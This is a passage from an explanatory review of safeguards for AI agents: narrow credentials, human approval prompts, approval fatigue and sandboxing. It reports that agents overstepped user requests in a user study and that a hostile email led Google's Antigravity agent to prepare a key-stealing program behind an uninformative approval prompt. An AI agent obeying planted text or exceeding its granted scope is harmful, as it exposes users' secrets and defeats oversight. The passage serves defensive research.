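| **Required human review** | The agent proposes a change, and the site stays as it is until a maintainer accepts it. | Activation |

A separate account of this kind would have helped in the Google ADK case, but it would not help when the powerful agent reads the stranger's text itself.

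Jha and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's credentials to the permissions its task requires. For example, an agent repairing a failing test should not be able to change how the project publishes its software. They also suggest that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Instruction files need the same review and version control as program code.

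Jha and colleagues give this advice without measuring how much each step reduces second-order attacks. Some of it hardly needs testing, because an account without permission to edit a page cannot edit it, however persuasive the planted text is. It is uncertain whether organisations can set permissions narrowly enough without stopping useful work. Narrow permissions also don't solve the confused deputy problem, since a maintenance agent that is allowed to change headings can change one for a visitor as easily as for a maintainer.

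Isolation has a similar limit, since it protects the computer but not the online services that the agent can reach with valid credentials.

### Do people stop the actions they should?

With approval prompts, a person makes the judgement that permissions cannot. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well this works with 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some people approved every action, some relied on a model to review each one, and others set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

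The rules gave the weakest protection. The share of unwanted actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with rules than with individual approval, and 14.5 points lower than with the reviewing model. Based on the published counts, the shares were about 40% with rules, 60% with individual approval and 54% with the model.

Most people avoided deciding in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time needed to set the rules.

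The agent in this study overstepped without any planted text. People might be more suspicious of an obvious attack, or less suspicious of a well-disguised one. Still, people who had to approve each action individually let through about four in ten of the unwanted ones, so human approval can't be the only safeguard.

### Approval fatigue

People can stop reading approval prompts when they appear too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users choose automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

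Experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than others, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They may be supervising the work as a whole instead of each command. This supervision helps only if they notice a problem in time. In Wang's benchmark, GPT-4o-mini typically took the harmful action one step after reading the planted text.

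Defenders of approvals want fewer approval prompts, reserved for the decisions that matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several ways to do this. A person can approve a plan instead of each step. The harness can let commands run freely inside an isolated environment, which requires the isolation to be set up correctly. Software can also assess each action and request approval only for risky ones.

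According to the paper, from May 2026, no product had adopted this last approach, although it could provide both security and fewer interruptions. The automatic approval modes of Claude Code and Codex are close to it, but they let the malicious program run in the Friendly Fire tests, so other limits are still needed alongside automatic screening.

### Prompts that hide what will run

A person who reads every approval prompt may still not know what they are approving. *Nothing to See Here* (Padilla Soqui, 2026) describes a test of Google's Antigravity in which a hostile email led the agent to prepare a program that stole private keys. The user approved the program after seeing a prompt that showed its name and location, but not what it did, which files it would collect or where it would send them.

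Padilla Soqui's company, Straiker, sells security products for agents. The article gives no success rate. The agent's summary disclosed the upload afterwards, although the article presents the agent as hiding its actions from the user. The details missing from the prompt explain the failure at least as well as concealment by the agent does. Google classed the report as a duplicate of an earlier one.

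The problem affects more than one product. In 31 of the 290 reports about agents and files, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information, often because it showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* also finds that most approval prompts in products show only the raw command on one line.

Padilla Soqui proposes that software outside the model write the approval prompt, so that an attacker who deceives the agent cannot also control the explanation. The prompt could list the files, destination and account involved. The harness must run exactly what the person approved, because Jha and colleagues point out that a file can change between approval and execution.

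### Lost autonomy

People use agents so that they don't have to attend to every step, and having to approve each one removes that benefit. Approval is even less practical for a scheduled task that runs at night. Strict permissions can also stop an agent from finishing jobs that need several tools.

Saboo and Dong reply that a model can have more autonomy within firm limits, since it can choose its own approach while other software controls refunds and network access. Human review can work similarly. A coding agent can work alone for hours and then submit a pull request, which a maintainer accepts or rejects. This kind of review limited the damage in the Google ADK case.

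Jha and colleagues want the amount of oversight to depend on the risk of each change, but they note that nobody has properly tested this for coding agents. Reviewing only the finished work is also not enough, because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* stresses, an agent's actions may have effects that never appear in its code. A password can be stolen before anyone reviews the code, as with the fix agent in Google's repository, so an agent that works unsupervised still needs narrow credentials and restricted network access.
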